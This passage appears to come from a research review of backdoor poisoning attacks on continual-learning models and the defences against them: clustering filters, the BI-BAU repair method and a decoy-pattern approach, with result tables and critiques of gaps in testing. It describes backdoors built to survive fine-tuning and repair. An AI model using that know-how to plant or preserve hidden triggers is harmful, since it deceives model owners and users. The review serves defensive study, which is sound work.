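The test therefore measures how similar the image's features are to the class's average features. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this cancellation in a technical note.

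At test time, the model uses the expert whose stored class averages are closest to the image's features in the frozen network.

### Results of the filter

The table compares the defended model with five undefended learners that use stored examples. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR, undefended learners | ASR, defended | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | BadNets patch | 13–52% | 0.4% | 99.1% |
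| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | Latent task backdoor | 9–25% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | Red Alarm | 11–34% | 0.5% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | BadNets patch | 1–45% | 0.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Latent task backdoor | 11–42% | 0.1% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Red Alarm | 2–46% | 0.5% | 91.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | BadNets patch | 1–47% | 0.2% | 91.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | Latent task backdoor | 20–68% | 1.2% | 92.1% |
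| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | Red Alarm | 1–51% | 0.5% | 91.8% |

A better comparison is between the same expanding model with and without the defence. Over three runs on CIFAR-100 with a BadNets patch, filtering and relabelling cut the attack success rate from 27.5% to 0.1%. Accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 91.2%, so the model's high accuracy comes mainly from the separate experts. The defence also trains on each task for six passes, while the undefended learners train for one.

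It is unclear how much the recovery step, relabelling, helps. In the three-run comparison, accuracy was slightly higher without relabelling (91.4%) than with it. In a separate test that added the components one at a time, relabelling raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Much of the poison may also have been trivial to find. In a diagnostic test on CIFAR-10, the attacker labeled every poisoned image as class 0, which belongs to the first task. In every later task, the owner could set aside poisoned images without clustering, because their label did not belong to that task. If the main experiments also used one fixed label, clustering was needed to find the poison in only one of the five, ten or twenty tasks. An attacker could avoid this label check by choosing a label from the current task, as Zhong and colleagues' attacker did.

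Lin and colleagues state a theorem that the filter's two clusters match the clean and poisoned images if the centres of the two groups are far enough apart. Their proof shows only that the estimated centres differ, so individual images can still end up in the wrong cluster. For example, if the features follow two bell curves of equal width with centres two standard deviations apart, the smallest gap that the theorem's assumptions allow, a split halfway between them misplaces 16% of each group.

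The extra storage is modest. Each expert adds about half a million weights, so the model grows from 86.2 million to 91.1 million weights over ten tasks. Besides the experts, the owner stores only class averages and reference gradients, not old images.

Two of the three attacks, the latent task backdoor and Red Alarm, were designed to persist, but these tests provide little evidence about persistence because every task contained poison. In the original latent task backdoor, the attacker controls the training of a whole task and so could skip the filter. Lin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs poisoned images that do not cluster.

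### What a repair makes the model forget

An owner who finds a backdoor too late to filter it out has to remove it from the weights. Zhu and colleagues treat this as continual learning with three tasks: the clean task, the backdoor and the repair. The repair should make the model forget the backdoor but not the clean task. They call removal complete if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a never-poisoned one on both clean and triggered images.

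If a repair changes the weights by a small amount δθ, the output for an image x changes by about ∇f(x)·δθ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. An ideal repair moves the weights back along the direction in which the backdoor moved them. The clean outputs stay the same if that direction is at right angles to the gradients for clean images. If the angle is 60 degrees, each step changes the clean outputs half as much as a step of the same length along the clean gradient, so removing the backdoor is likely to reduce accuracy on clean images too.

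Their method, BI-BAU, needs a small set of clean images, 5% of the training data in the experiments. It alters each image slightly so that the backdoored model misclassifies it but its true class remains recognizable, and trains the model to label the altered image correctly. Two further terms use elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in opposite ways. With θ_b for the backdoored weights and θ for the current ones, they are

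L_keep = (θ_b − θ)ᵀ F_clean (θ_b − θ)

L_leave = 1 / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀ F_altered (θ_b − θ)]

The first loss term is the usual penalty on changing the weights, with importance computed on clean images. The second, L_leave, uses the altered images and rewards change, falling from 1 to 0.1 as the weighted distance grows from 0 to 9. Together, they hold in place the weights that clean images depend on and move those that the imitation triggers depend on.

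Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of these additions, grouping each EWC term with a related term that shapes the altered images. The table shows averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10. "Retuning" means briefly training the model on a few poisoned examples, which revived the backdoor after other repairs.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 99.5% | – |
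| Training on altered images only | 85.1% | 5.3% | 65.7% |
| With the terms that preserve clean skills | 87.1% | 10.2% | 74.6% |
| With the terms that remove the backdoor | 80.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% |

The terms that preserve clean skills recovered two points of accuracy but also kept more of the BadNets patch backdoor. Its ASR rose from 17% to 40%, which accounts for the whole rise in the average ASR. Because those terms include more than EWC, the test cannot show whether EWC protected the backdoor.

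Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the best version of BI-BAU reduced the average ASR from 99.6% to 1.4%, while accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.6%. Across ten attacks, the ASR after retuning averaged 12.5%, compared with 10.0% for a reference repair that used real triggered images and 45.2% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell most when the trigger was closely entangled with ordinary features. Against SIG, a clean-label attack, it fell from 88.8% to 78.3%. When Zhu and colleagues made triggered images resemble the target class, BI-BAU still cut the ASR to 6%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 75%.

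The experiments use a single clean task and give the owner clean images from all of it. After a model has learned ten tasks, its owner may have clean images only from the tenth. F_clean would then protect only the tenth task during the repair. Nobody has tested how much of the model's skill on the other nine would survive.

### A visible decoy

*Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer, 2023) instead proposes leaving the poison in the data and training the model on the owner's own clearly visible pattern, to try to overpower a faint trigger such as the one Umer and Polikar used in their attacks. The owner does not need to know the trigger's shape, size or position, or which task and class the attacker is targeting.

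The journal article *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024) describes a method that aims to classify poisoned examples correctly rather than detect them. The article reports considerably better robustness on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for learners that replay either stored or generated examples.

The decoy relies on the trigger being weak, so it may work less well against a visible patch. WaNet, the least visible of Li and colleagues' three triggers, also faded fastest under fine-tuning, so the decoy may work best against triggers that ordinary updates already tend to erase.

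### Which persistent attacks have met which defences

The table lists the main tests of attacks designed to survive or exploit later training.

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latent task backdoor | SentiNet, I-BAU | Survived both, in versions adapted to each |
| Latent task backdoor, Red Alarm | Lin and colleagues' filter and experts | ASR of 1.2% or less |
| Flat backdoors | Ordinary fine-tuning, NAD, FT-SAM | Survived all three on CIFAR-10 |
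| Jiang and colleagues' single-neuron backdoor | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Fine-Pruning | Mostly escaped detection and survived pruning |
| P-Trojan | BadActs | Detector flagged 99% of triggered prompts |
| BadCLIP, an attack on image-text models | CleanCLIP, BI-BAU | ASR of 92% after CleanCLIP, low after BI-BAU |

For the first row, Guo and colleagues gave no figures for I-BAU against an unmodified backdoor. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, I-BAU cut the ASR of an ordinary BadNets patch from 99.7% to 1.5%. The adapted latent attack kept an ASR of 88%, so it seems much harder to remove, although the comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models differently.

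General-purpose defences also did poorly against the latent attack in Lin and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 19% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68% with fine-tuning that seeks flat regions of the loss, compared with 9% to 25% in the undefended learners.

The largest gap concerns backdoors in downloaded weights. Lin and colleagues' filter relies on a trustworthy pretrained network, so it offers no obvious protection if that network is backdoored. BI-BAU is meant for downloaded models, but the attacks Zhu and colleagues list include neither P-Trojan nor the flat backdoors of Pham and colleagues. Flat backdoors would be a hard test because they keep working when the weights change. Jiang and colleagues' backdoor poses another problem. BI-BAU searches for changes that cause errors, but this backdoor's trigger causes few until the user adds a class.

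No one has tested activation clustering or the decoy against any of the attacks in the table. Nor has anyone repaired a model, trained it on several new clean tasks and then tried the old trigger. Retuning is not such a test, because it uses poisoned examples. Shin and Park, and later Jin and colleagues, showed that clean fine-tuning can revive a backdoor that an attacker has deliberately suppressed, so ordinary updates might also revive one that an owner has incompletely removed.
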